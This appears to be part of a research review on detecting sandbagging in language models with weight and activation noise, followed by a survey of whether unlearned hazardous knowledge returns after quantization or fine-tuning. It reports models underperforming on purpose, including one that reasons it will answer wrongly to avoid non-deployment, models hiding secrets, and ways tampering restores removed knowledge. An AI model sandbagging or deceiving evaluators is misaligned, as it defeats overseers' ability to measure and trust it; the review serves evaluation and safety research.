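### Results in three settings

Tice and colleagues tested models that underperformed for different reasons. Some had instructions in the prompt to do badly. Two were "password-locked", meaning they showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, had no instruction to underperform but found a reason to. The table shows some of the results. AI2 is a set of school science questions. The last column gives the result for the same model with a normal prompt, with the password, or without the reason to underperform.

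| Setting | Model | Benchmark | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when doing its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Phi-3-medium | AI2 | 10.286 | 1.028 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.1-70B | AI2 | 2.737 | 1.000 |
| Instructions | Mistral-7B | WMDP | 2.481 | 1.045 |
| Instructions | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 1.797 | 1.143 |
| Instructions | Llama-3-8B | WMDP | 1.178 | 1.074 |
| Password lock | DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | 5.000 | 1.000 |
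| Password lock | Mistral-7B | WMDP | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Incentive | Mistral Large | GSM8K | 1.515 | 1.075 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every comparison. The difference was statistically significant wherever the researchers repeated the measurement, but they measured Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B only once.

Mistral Large is the most realistic case. It was prompted to do its best, but one of the files it read contained a developer's note that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. The original model solved only 66.6% of 30 mathematics problems, while two noisy versions solved all 30. In one sample of its reasoning, the original model wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay within the safe range, but the two noisy versions never mentioned the note.

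Other methods could also expose this sandbagging. When the researchers deleted a prompt phrase about someone monitoring the answers, the model returned to full performance without any noise. An evaluator who read the model's reasoning would also have found the sandbagging. The experiment shows that noise can restore an ability that a model hides without being told to, but it doesn't show that noise can find sandbagging that other methods miss.

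Tice and colleagues then trained a small decision-tree program to recognise sandbagging from the improvement ratio alone. They tested it only on models absent from its training data, and it was right 96.2% of the time on average. That average gives Llama-3.1-70B, with 6 tests, as much weight as Llama-3-8B, with 50. If every test counts equally, the accuracy is about 95%. Accuracy was lowest, at 90%, for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-small.

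Half of these tests involved a sandbagging model, probably a far higher share than an evaluator would meet in practice. If 1 model in 100 sandbags and the program is right 95% of the time about both kinds of model, then out of 10,000 models it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that sandbag. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six of the flagged models would not be sandbagging.

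Trying more samples of noise recovered more of the hidden ability. For three models, the researchers took the noise scale that had worked best and drew 100 new samples at that scale. The best score kept rising as the number of samples grew from 1 to 100, though the gains shrank as a model approached its normal performance. The researchers found no rule for predicting how many samples a new model would need. The most effective scale ranged from 0.0004 for Mistral-7B to 0.0052 for the password-locked DeepSeek model.

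They argue that the rises are distinctive enough for an evaluator to recognise without an honest version of the model for comparison. They also acknowledge that they had only one case of sandbagging without instructions or a password lock, and that it is unclear whether the method would work on sandbagging that develops by itself during training. They add that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise could destroy before it disrupts the sandbagging.

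### How much of the rise is luck?

The improvement ratio compares one ordinary score with the best of 500, so luck alone will usually push it above 1. Suppose a model that is doing its best gets 70 of 100 questions right. It is sure of 60 and always misses 20, and the other 20 are toss-ups, of which it happens to get 10 right. Weak noise tips each toss-up one way or the other at random. If 100 of the 500 noisy versions have noise this weak, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them gets 15 or more of the toss-ups right. Its score is then at least 75 and the ratio at least

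75 / 70 ≈ 1.07,

although the noise has uncovered no ability at all. The ratios that Tice and colleagues report for models doing their best, between 1.00 and 1.14, are about what this kind of luck would produce.

Comparing a suspect model with an honest one doesn't fully correct for this, because the same luck raises a low score by a larger ratio. Five lucky answers turn 70 into 75, a ratio of 1.07, but they turn 20 into 25, a ratio of 1.25. Luck could explain Llama-3-8B's ratio of 1.178 on WMDP. It isn't a plausible explanation for Mistral Large's result, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would have only about a 0.3% chance (500 × (2/3)^30) of getting even one perfect score in 500 attempts.

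Luck also affects the experiment with 100 draws, because the best of 100 scores tends to be higher than the best of five even when the model is hiding nothing. An evaluator can check for this by choosing the best noisy version on one half of the questions and testing it on the other half. In the example above, the lucky version's score would drop to about 70.

A real improvement would survive that check, but it still wouldn't prove sandbagging. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* found that random perturbations can produce lasting gains in mathematics even in ordinary models. This weakens the noise test's first assumption, that noise almost never helps an honest model, at least when someone picks the best of many perturbations.

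### What does a ratio of 10.286 mean?

Noise can also raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without exposing a hidden ability. Random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options, but a model that can identify the correct answers and is instructed to avoid them scores less. If noise leaves that model unable to follow its instructions or identify the correct answers, its choices will become random and its score will rise to about 25%.

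The largest ratio that Tice and colleagues report is 10.286, for Phi-3-medium on AI2. Very different pairs of starting and final scores could give this ratio, but no score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started at or below 1 / 10.286, or 9.7%, which is far below chance.

| Score without noise | Best score with noise | Likely explanation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 25% | Guessing alone |
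| 7% | 72% | Knowing about 63% of the answers and guessing the rest |
| 9.7% | 100% | Knowing every answer |

The middle row is probably close to the actual scores, because 72 / 7 rounds to 10.286 and both numbers are possible scores on a 100-question test. This is only a reconstruction, since the published ratio is an average over repeated tests. If it is right, guessing alone would give a ratio of 25 / 7, or about 3.6, and the model's knowledge would account for the rest. The noise uncovered a great deal of knowledge, but the published ratio overstates the amount.

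Even without added noise, a score of 7% would also be evidence of hidden knowledge. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions would produce 7 or fewer right answers only about three times in a million. A model that scores this low must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them, unless the scoring program marked it down for answering in the wrong format.

The objection applies to all nine Phi-3 results, because the researchers told those models to answer incorrectly. It is weaker for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, because the researchers told them to get only about three-quarters wrong. If they obeyed, they started at about 25%, and guessing could not have raised their scores much. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50%, and guessing alone could produce Llama-3-8B's ratio of 1.21 if the model started at about 41%.

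The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment, where they told Llama-3-8B to get no more than a given percentage of the AI2 questions right. Noise raised its score by more than 10% at every target below 70%. At the higher targets, the model was already scoring well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a switch to guessing would have lowered its score.

The objection doesn't apply to the GSM8K results either, because the model has to work out a number and a blind guess is almost always wrong. These results cover Mistral Large, the password-locked DeepSeek model, and two models instructed to underperform, whose ratios were about 1.8 and 1.9. DeepSeek's ratio of 5 is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.67, possibly because the model solved only a few problems without noise.

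### Later tests found much less

A separate team, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), replicated the basic effect in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. When they added noise to models that had been instructed to underperform, the models' best scores typically doubled. They then tried the method on two 70-billion-parameter models that had been trained, rather than prompted, to underperform on certain tasks. The researchers already knew which tasks these were.

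The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 (spread ±0.116) on tasks where these models were sandbagging and 1.038 (±0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant but too small to classify individual results reliably. If the ratios follow bell curves with those spreads, a cut-off midway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagging and wrongly flag about 36% of the other results. Noise also raised some scores after the researchers had supplied the password that unlocked a model's full ability.

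Taylor and colleagues propose that noise detects under-elicitation in general, meaning any score below a model's real ability, whether or not the shortfall is deliberate. To test this, they measured how far each score had fallen from the original model's score before sandbagging training. Larger drops went with higher improvement ratios, with a correlation of 0.74, and the trend was about the same with and without the password. One model also improved under noise on two benchmarks where nobody had meant it to underperform, perhaps because its training had accidentally damaged its performance there.

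Part of that correlation is probably arithmetic, because the shortfall and the ratio are both calculated from the score without noise, and both rise when that score is lower. Suppose the original model scores 90 and noise adds five points to any score by chance. A version that scores 90 has no shortfall and a ratio of 1.06, while one that scores 50 has a shortfall of 40 and a ratio of 1.10. The two measures would be correlated even if noise recovered no hidden ability. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the correlation. If locked and unlocked models with the same shortfall respond to noise in the same way, the response can't show whether a shortfall is deliberate.

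Roger had already found mixed results in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025). In software testing, "fuzzing" means feeding a program random inputs to expose faults, and Roger used the term for adding noise inside a model. He also co-authored the later version of Tice and colleagues' paper, so his post is not entirely independent of it. However, he added noise to the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of to the weights.

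The noise sometimes made the model more likely to disclose what had influenced its answers. In one test, a small square marked the correct option in a series of multiplication problems. The model tended to follow the mark even when it pointed to a wrong answer, and gave some other reason for its choice. With noise, it mentioned the mark more often. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, it never mentioned one, so the noise was not producing the word at random. Noise also helped when he told the model to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes. The effect was large when the model had to answer immediately but only moderate when it could reason first, partly because its step-by-step reasoning often overrode the instruction even without noise.

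A password-locked mathematics model was much harder to unlock. On 32 problems, noise made no difference when the model always chose its most probable next word. When it sampled its words at random, even the best of 100 sets of noise gave only a small improvement. Roger also used noisy versions of the model to generate solutions and trained the model on the best ones, but this worked no better than the same procedure without noise. He called the overall results "lukewarm".

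A more directed search may work better than random noise. Roger also tried MELBO, which looks for activation changes with large effects on the model's later computation, and it elicited candid answers more efficiently. In a comment on the post, a researcher who develops MELBO reported finding a vector that raised a password-locked model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 3% to 23%. Another comment cited an earlier study in which fuzzing was the best of several strategies for identifying which of two models was fine-tuned to be misaligned.

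In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation noise could expose hidden facts rather than hidden skills. The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a particular word, a coded instruction, or the user's gender. A smaller auditor model then tried to work out the secret from the models' replies to direct questions. The figures below are the auditor's success rates, except in the middle column, which measures how closely its best guess matched the instruction.

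| What the auditor received | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary reply | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| A reply under activation noise | 1.4% | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| A reply with more random word choice | 1.6% | 23.0% | 59.8% |
| A reply that began with words chosen by the researchers | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |

Cywiński and colleagues conclude that noise brought no significant improvement, even after they tuned its strength and the layer where they added it. This conclusion is slightly too strong for the coded instruction, where the gain of 3.4 points is well outside the reported margins of error. But making the model's word choice more random, without changing its activations, helped more in all three cases. The researchers attribute most of the small gain to less coherent text, which occasionally contained a clue such as a gendered emoji.

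Adding noise on top of the most effective settings for the last row did not help either. The score for the coded instruction fell from 95.9% to 92.3%, and the other two scores barely changed. The researchers describe this combination as highly effective for the secret word, but in their main test it raised the success rate only from 4.3% to 4.7%, which is within the margin of error.

### Why do the results disagree?

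Noise can raise a score only if the suppression is more fragile than the ability. Imagine a model that can solve 80 of 100 problems but holds itself to 30, so it is hiding 50. If a share A of its ability and a share C of its suppression survive the noise, a simple model of its score is

A × [30 + 50 × (1 − C)].

| Ability that survives | Suppression that survives | Score | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
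| 100% | 100% | 30 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 63 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 80% | 36 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 20 | 0.7 |

The model is hiding the same 50 problems in every row, but only the second row gives a clear warning.

Noise can probably disrupt an instruction in the prompt easily, because the model only has to lose track of one sentence. This would explain why scores roughly doubled for models instructed to underperform but rose by only about 9% for Taylor and colleagues' models. It also fits the Mistral Large result, where the noisy versions with perfect scores no longer mentioned the developer's note. In these cases noise may erase part of the prompt, much as it erased whole requests in Olszowiec and colleagues' looped models.

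Training can't be the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues got ratios of 3 and 5 from password-locked models. Task difficulty may also matter. One commenter on Roger's post suggested that deception is more complex than telling the truth, so anything that impairs a model should make it more truthful. By the same reasoning, if a task is complex enough, an impaired model would lose the ability to do it before it lost the ability to deceive. Tice and colleagues' password-locked models answered multiple-choice questions and school-level word problems, while Roger's had to solve harder mathematics. However, Taylor and colleagues detected some improvement on longer tasks that required tools, so difficulty doesn't always hide the effect.

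The origin of the ability may matter too. If Chen and colleagues are right that fine-tuning creates smaller basins than pretraining, sandbagging learned in fine-tuning should break before an ability learned in pretraining. If the ability also comes from fine-tuning, there is no reason to expect it to outlast the sandbagging.

The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Tice and colleagues looked for the best of 500 noisy versions, and could pick out a rare success because they had the answers to the benchmark. Cywiński and colleagues measured how often an auditor guessed correctly from a single noisy reply, without knowing which replies to trust. Noise that makes most answers worse and a few much better would look impressive on the first measure but useless on the second. Tice and colleagues also perturbed weights throughout the model, whereas Roger, like Cywiński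 and colleagues, perturbed the activations of a single layer.

### What can an evaluator say after a positive result?

If a model scores much better with noise, an evaluator can say that its ordinary score understates what its weights can do. Even this claim requires that the gain persist on new questions, exceed what guessing could produce, and be larger than the gain that luck would give a model that isn't hiding anything and starts with an equally low score. The noisy score on the new questions is then a rough lower limit on the model's ability. The actual ability may be higher, since the noise has probably damaged it too.

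A claim of sandbagging needs other evidence, because many innocent faults could give the same result. The model might have misread the test format, refused harmless questions, or lost some skill in later fine-tuning. The noise showed that Mistral Large could have solved the problems, but the evidence of intent came from its written reasoning, in which it explained why it would answer incorrectly.

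For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model underperforms deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could help someone do harm needs an estimate of its real ability, and either kind of shortfall is misleading. Adding noise can help with that estimate even when most of the resulting replies are wrong, as long as someone can check them. Roger gives the example of searching for a secret signal that an AI system might use to coordinate with a copy of itself assigned to monitor it. A method that found the signal once in 10,000 attempts would still be valuable, because candidate signals are easy to test.

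A negative result is much weaker evidence. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models had an average ratio of 1.094, within the range of 1.00 to 1.14 that Tice and colleagues found for models that were not sandbagging. An evaluator who saw a ratio of 1.09 therefore couldn't tell whether the model was sandbagging.

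## Does unlearned knowledge return when the weights are changed?

It usually does. Brief fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge that current unlearning methods appear to remove, and with some methods, rounding the weights to 4 bits is enough. Several newer methods withstand rounding well, but fine-tuning remains a much harder test.

### How unlearning methods work

Many methods train the model on two losses at once,

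L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, L_retain falls as it gets better on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

The simplest way to build L_forget is gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent reverses each step to make it less probable. The model's loss on a text has no upper limit, so the process can continue until the model is unable to write anything sensible. Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by pushing less hard as it succeeds. If r is a passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent is

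2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where β is often 0.1. At the start r = 1, so the push is 1. Once every token of a 100-token passage has become 37% less probable, r is about 10⁻²⁰ and the push is only 0.02.

Other methods work on the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Random misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains the model to minimise

‖a(x) − cu‖² on the forget set, plus α‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖² on the retain set.

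Here a(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer, a₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same text, and c sets how far training pushes the activation. Texts about the forgotten subject therefore produce nearly the same meaningless activation, while other texts produce their usual ones. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations for forgotten subjects at right angles to their original direction, and RepNoise makes them resemble Gaussian noise.

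At each training step, TAR simulates an attacker fine-tuning a copy of the model, then adjusts the real weights so that the same attack would recover less of the unlearned knowledge. Hossain and colleagues tested the versions of TAR made for refusal.

### Why a low score is not enough

Apart from the simulated attacks in TAR, none of these losses measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The loss falls when the model stops using the knowledge, whatever the reason. In Che and colleagues' version of RMU, for example, training changed only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32. Any biology knowledge in the other 29 layers remained, although the later layers now received scrambled input.

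A model can also fail questions about the forgotten subject because it fails all questions. This often happens after gradient ascent without a retain set, with the model scoring zero on questions about both the forgotten subject and other subjects.

Accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model knows something, even without any unlearning. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text, some with a set of target facts and some without, and checked how well 13 measures distinguished the two groups. Accuracy on classification questions ranked a model trained with the facts above one trained without them only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A statistical test based on the probabilities of right and wrong answers did so 99% of the time.

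### Rounding brings forgotten text back

Rounding the weights is a useful test because it adds no information about the forgotten subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* to models that had memorised either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent or NPO to unlearn the texts, either alone or with an added loss on the retain set. That loss was either the ordinary training loss or a KL-divergence penalty on changes in the model's word probabilities.

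The methods with a retain-set loss left an average of 21% of the knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how much of the novels' text the models could continue word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the models' scores on questions about the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim recall, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | 4 bits |
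|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

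Rounding did not improve recall in the model retrained without the novels, so rounding was not producing the text by accident. After rounding, the unlearned models also scored about 50 on retained knowledge, nearly the same as the rounded original, so rounding reversed the side effects of unlearning as well as the unlearning itself. Two more careful rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample texts to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results on the news articles.

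The 83% depends on the choice of baseline, because rounding also damages the original model's memory. Zhang and colleagues report 89% recovery for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, dividing the unlearned model's score after rounding (75.6) by the rounded original's (85.3). Dividing by the unrounded original's 99.8 gives 76%. On that stricter comparison, their published scores show an average recovery of about 62% for the four methods with a retain-set loss, across both datasets and both measures of memory. This is still a large recovery from a procedure that many people use only to save computer memory.

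### Why 4 bits and not 8?

Unlearning usually changes the weights very little. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined use peak rates of about 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in Llama-3-8B's original training. The retain-set loss limits the changes further, so many weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

We can work out how many. With N bits, the spacing between permitted values is

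Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1).

If the weights span −0.4 to 0.4, the spacing is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.4 / 128 = 0.003125 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning raises a weight by δ = 0.001. At 4 bits, every weight between 0.075 and 0.125 rounds to 0.10. A weight of 0.1100 moves to 0.1110 and still rounds to 0.10, but one of 0.1245 moves to 0.1255 and rounds to 0.15. Only weights in the last 0.001 of the interval cross the boundary. If weights are spread evenly across the interval, the probability that the rounded value changes is therefore

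δ / Δ,

as long as δ is smaller than Δ.

| Bits | Spacing, Δ | Chance that the rounded value changes | Size of the change if it does | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.003125 | 32% | 0.003125 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

After 4-bit rounding, 98% of the weights are the same as they would have been without unlearning. A change of Δ, the spacing between rounding levels, is certain to alter the rounded weight, but a change of half that size still alters it half the time, so Δ is not the minimum that Zhang and colleagues say it is.

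The overlap was even greater in a real model. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, used gradient ascent with retain training to make Llama-2-7B unlearn the news articles. The average weight moved by only 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. When each weight matrix had its own rounding scale, 99.0% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model at 8 bits, and 99.94% did at 4 bits.

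The overlap can't be the whole explanation. The few weights that cross a boundary jump far enough to make up for the rest, as the last column of the table shows. If 1,000 weights each rise by 0.001, the total change is 1. After 4-bit rounding, about 20 of them rise by 0.05, and the total is still 1. The 8-bit results raise a similar doubt, because forgetting survived 8-bit rounding in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of the rounded weights were unchanged. The two teams may have used different rounding scales, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

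The size of the rounding errors probably matters too. At a spacing of 0.05, rounding shifts a typical weight by about 0.014, 14 times the unlearning change in the example. That much disturbance may undo a suppression made of tiny coordinated changes, even when it leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Noise appears to uncover the abilities of sandbagging models in the same way. Adding random noise of equal size to an unlearned model, without rounding it, would help show how much of the recovery comes from disturbance alone.

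### Methods that survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SURE, a method that trains only the parts of the model most involved in the text to be forgotten, at a higher learning rate. Added to gradient ascent with a KL penalty, SURE cut verbatim recall of the novels after 4-bit quantization from 75.6 to 16.4. The results depended heavily on the settings. With retain training instead of the KL penalty, SURE lowered the model's score on general factual questions from 6.7 to zero.

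LoRA offers another way to concentrate the changes. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained the added matrices at a learning rate of 0.0001 or more, merged them into Llama-2-7B's weights, and rounded the result. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, verbatim recall and knowledge of the novels stayed near zero after 4-bit rounding. For NPO with retain training, LoRA raised the 4-bit score for retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) likewise makes larger changes in selected layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, more of the changed weights crossed a 4-bit boundary than with methods that train the whole model.

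*DurableUn* (2026) reports a test of seven unlearning methods in which the added LoRA matrices were rounded without first being merged into the model. The method that had produced the most forgetting before rounding was the most fragile afterwards. Models with the matrices merged in before rounding behaved differently, so an evaluator should round the model in the form people will use.

QUAIL takes a less direct approach. For each possible next token, Mishra and Mehreen compare the score z′ that the unlearned model gives it with the original model's score z, and penalise any difference smaller than a margin:

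penalty = average of max(0, 0.5 − |z′ − z|).

They argue that a large enough difference in the scores forces the weights across rounding boundaries. This doesn't follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a score without any weight crossing a boundary. The 0.5 was also chosen by hand rather than calculated from the spacing of the weights.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first locate the layers whose feed-forward blocks contribute most to recalling facts. They then train those blocks to turn the representation of the forgotten text away from its original direction, and remove any part of each weight change that would disturb the retain set. The method was not designed specifically to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents another method, MASC, and tests it under 4-bit rounding.

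| Method | Text to forget | Verbatim recall of the original | After unlearning | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | News | 42.2 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| QUAIL, lowest 4-bit recall | News | 42.2 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| QUAIL, setting its authors highlight | News | 42.2 | 26.1 | 35.0 |
| KUDA | News | 58.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| KUDA | Novels | 99.6 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| MASC | News | 57.3 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
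| MASC | Novels | 99.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mishra and Mehreen conclude that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on the news articles don't support this. The best of ten settings was practically no better than the same method without the margin, and most were worse. They found that the margin did help on a set of tweets labelled as true or false.

KUDA's results are much stronger. WMDP-Bio accuracy also stayed low after 4-bit rounding, at 29% for Zephyr-7B, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 60–74% before unlearning. General damage may account for some of the low accuracy, since Llama's MMLU score fell from 60.6 to 52.9 when rounded to 4 bits. But at 8 bits Llama scored 59.6 on MMLU and still only 29% on WMDP-Bio, so general damage can't explain most of the forgetting. Fang and colleagues also tested a prompt attack and an attempt to identify the training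 data, but not fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning unlearned models

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of unlearning methods under tampering. They used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology, and saved eight versions from different stages of each training run. Adding one public TAR model brought the total to 65. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which covered pruning, fine-tuning and perturbed activations.

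To pick the best version from each method, they calculated an unlearning score,

[(fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy) − (fall in general ability)] / (original accuracy − 0.25).

General ability is a weighted average of three tests. Half the weight goes to MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so reflects fluency. An unchanged model scores 0, and a perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting scored 0.96, the highest of the eight methods. It lowered accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

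The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method, where guessing gives 0.25.

| Method | Aim of the training | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | Raise loss on the forget set, lower it on the retain set | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| ELM | Write like a model without the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
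| RMU | Redirect activations at random | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | The same, despite perturbed activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Make activations resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | Turn activations at right angles | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PB&J | Remove selected directions from activations | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
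| TAR | Resist simulated fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Tampering with the weights restored 40 of the 44 points of accuracy that representation rerouting had removed. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by only 2 points, less than the 5 points that prompts added to the unmodified model, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would think the unlearning had worked almost perfectly. Tampering also restored all the accuracy removed by ELM and 31 of the 44 points removed by RMU, the most resistant of the methods that left the model fluent.

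Recovery was also fast. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. In the clearest case, a single step on 64 texts from a set of harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless papers can hardly have taught the model that much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

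TAR was the exception, as the best attack raised its accuracy by only 8 points. However, its MT-Bench score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the unmodified model, and it had trouble writing fluently. Its unlearning score was only 0.09. GradDiff was just as incoherent and still recovered to 0.67, so poor fluency alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance. TAR's training presumably made the knowledge harder to restore. But the simulated attacker in that training took 16 steps at a time, about as many as the real attackers took in many of the runs, so these results don't show how TAR would fare against much longer fine-tuning.

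Resistance to rounding is probably a poor predictor of resistance to fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used LoRA to train models with GradDiff, ELM and representation rerouting, at learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002, similar to those that Abitante and colleagues recommend for withstanding rounding. Fine-tuning restored all three to between 0.66 and 0.71. Fine-tuning on biology texts targets the forgotten subject, whereas rounding changes the weights without regard to subject, as random noise does.

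### Pruning and harmless fine-tuning

Some kinds of tampering use no information about the forgotten subject. Che and colleagues pruned the 15% of weights that contributed least to the models' activations, and separately fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text. Both attacks were weaker than fine-tuning on biology and behaved more like simple prompt attacks.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can bring back unlearned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with RMU. In the same experiment, removing certain directions from the activations, without changing the weights, brought biology accuracy back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as safety fine-tuning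 and mainly hid the knowledge. If pruning or unrelated fine-tuning brings knowledge back, that is therefore convincing evidence that the model still had it, but a model that passes these tests may still regain the knowledge as soon as someone trains it on the subject.

### Newer methods and other kinds of model

Unlearning methods published in 2026 have mostly slowed relearning rather than stopped it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and finds that the knowledge returns after enough fine-tuning, whichever method was used. Some models looked robust when the attacker trained only on the retain set, but recovered most of the forgotten answers once the attacker also had the forget set. Training on related material in place of the forgotten examples recovered far less.

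Even a model that had never seen the answers could learn them from the forget set, so how quickly a model recovers them is more informative than whether it does. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that makes models relearn the answers more slowly than gradient ascent or NPO does, but still faster than a model retrained without the forgotten data.

Unlearning methods that forget more before an attack have not reliably resisted it better. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and retention of 0.97 out of 1 for its new method, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method, PDU. Both methods did worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more resistant method, but describes models unlearned with current methods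 as quick to recover the knowledge. It cites a 2024 test by Deeb and Roger in which models unlearned with leading methods recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

Some new methods have not yet undergone comparable tests. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the model to give a chosen safe reply in place of the forgotten answer, while keeping the weight changes away from directions that the retain set uses. Accuracy on hazardous subjects falls close to chance. They report that the results are stable when they vary the prompts and the training settings, but neither check alters the weights of the finished model.

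Unlearning may be harder in models that also process images, because they can store the same fact in both visual and verbal form. Chen, He and colleagues compared ten unlearning methods on such models and gave each a score, where higher is better, for robustness to rounding the model's weights, relearning and examining the model's internal states.

| Model or method | Robustness to changes and inspection of the model | General ability |
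|---|---|---|
| Original, with the target knowledge | 0.835 | 0.421 |
| Never trained on the target knowledge | 0.839 | 0.444 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.996 | 0.066 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.894 | 0.400 |
| RMU | 0.846 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.873 | 0.382 |
| MIP-Editor, designed for image-and-text models | 0.828 | 0.451 |

Gradient ascent appears almost perfectly robust, but the model's general ability has collapsed, so it probably can't answer many questions on any topic. More seriously, the first two rows show that the original model, which has all the knowledge, scores almost the same as a model that never had it. The measure therefore can't show whether any of the ten methods removed the knowledge.

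Evidence on large models is missing. Where these studies state the size of the unlearned models, none has more than 8 billion parameters, which is less than a hundredth of the size of Inkling. In preliminary checks on refusal, Hossain and colleagues found that larger models resisted fine-tuning no better than small ones, but this remains untested for unlearning.

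## How can removed knowledge be told from suppressed knowledge?

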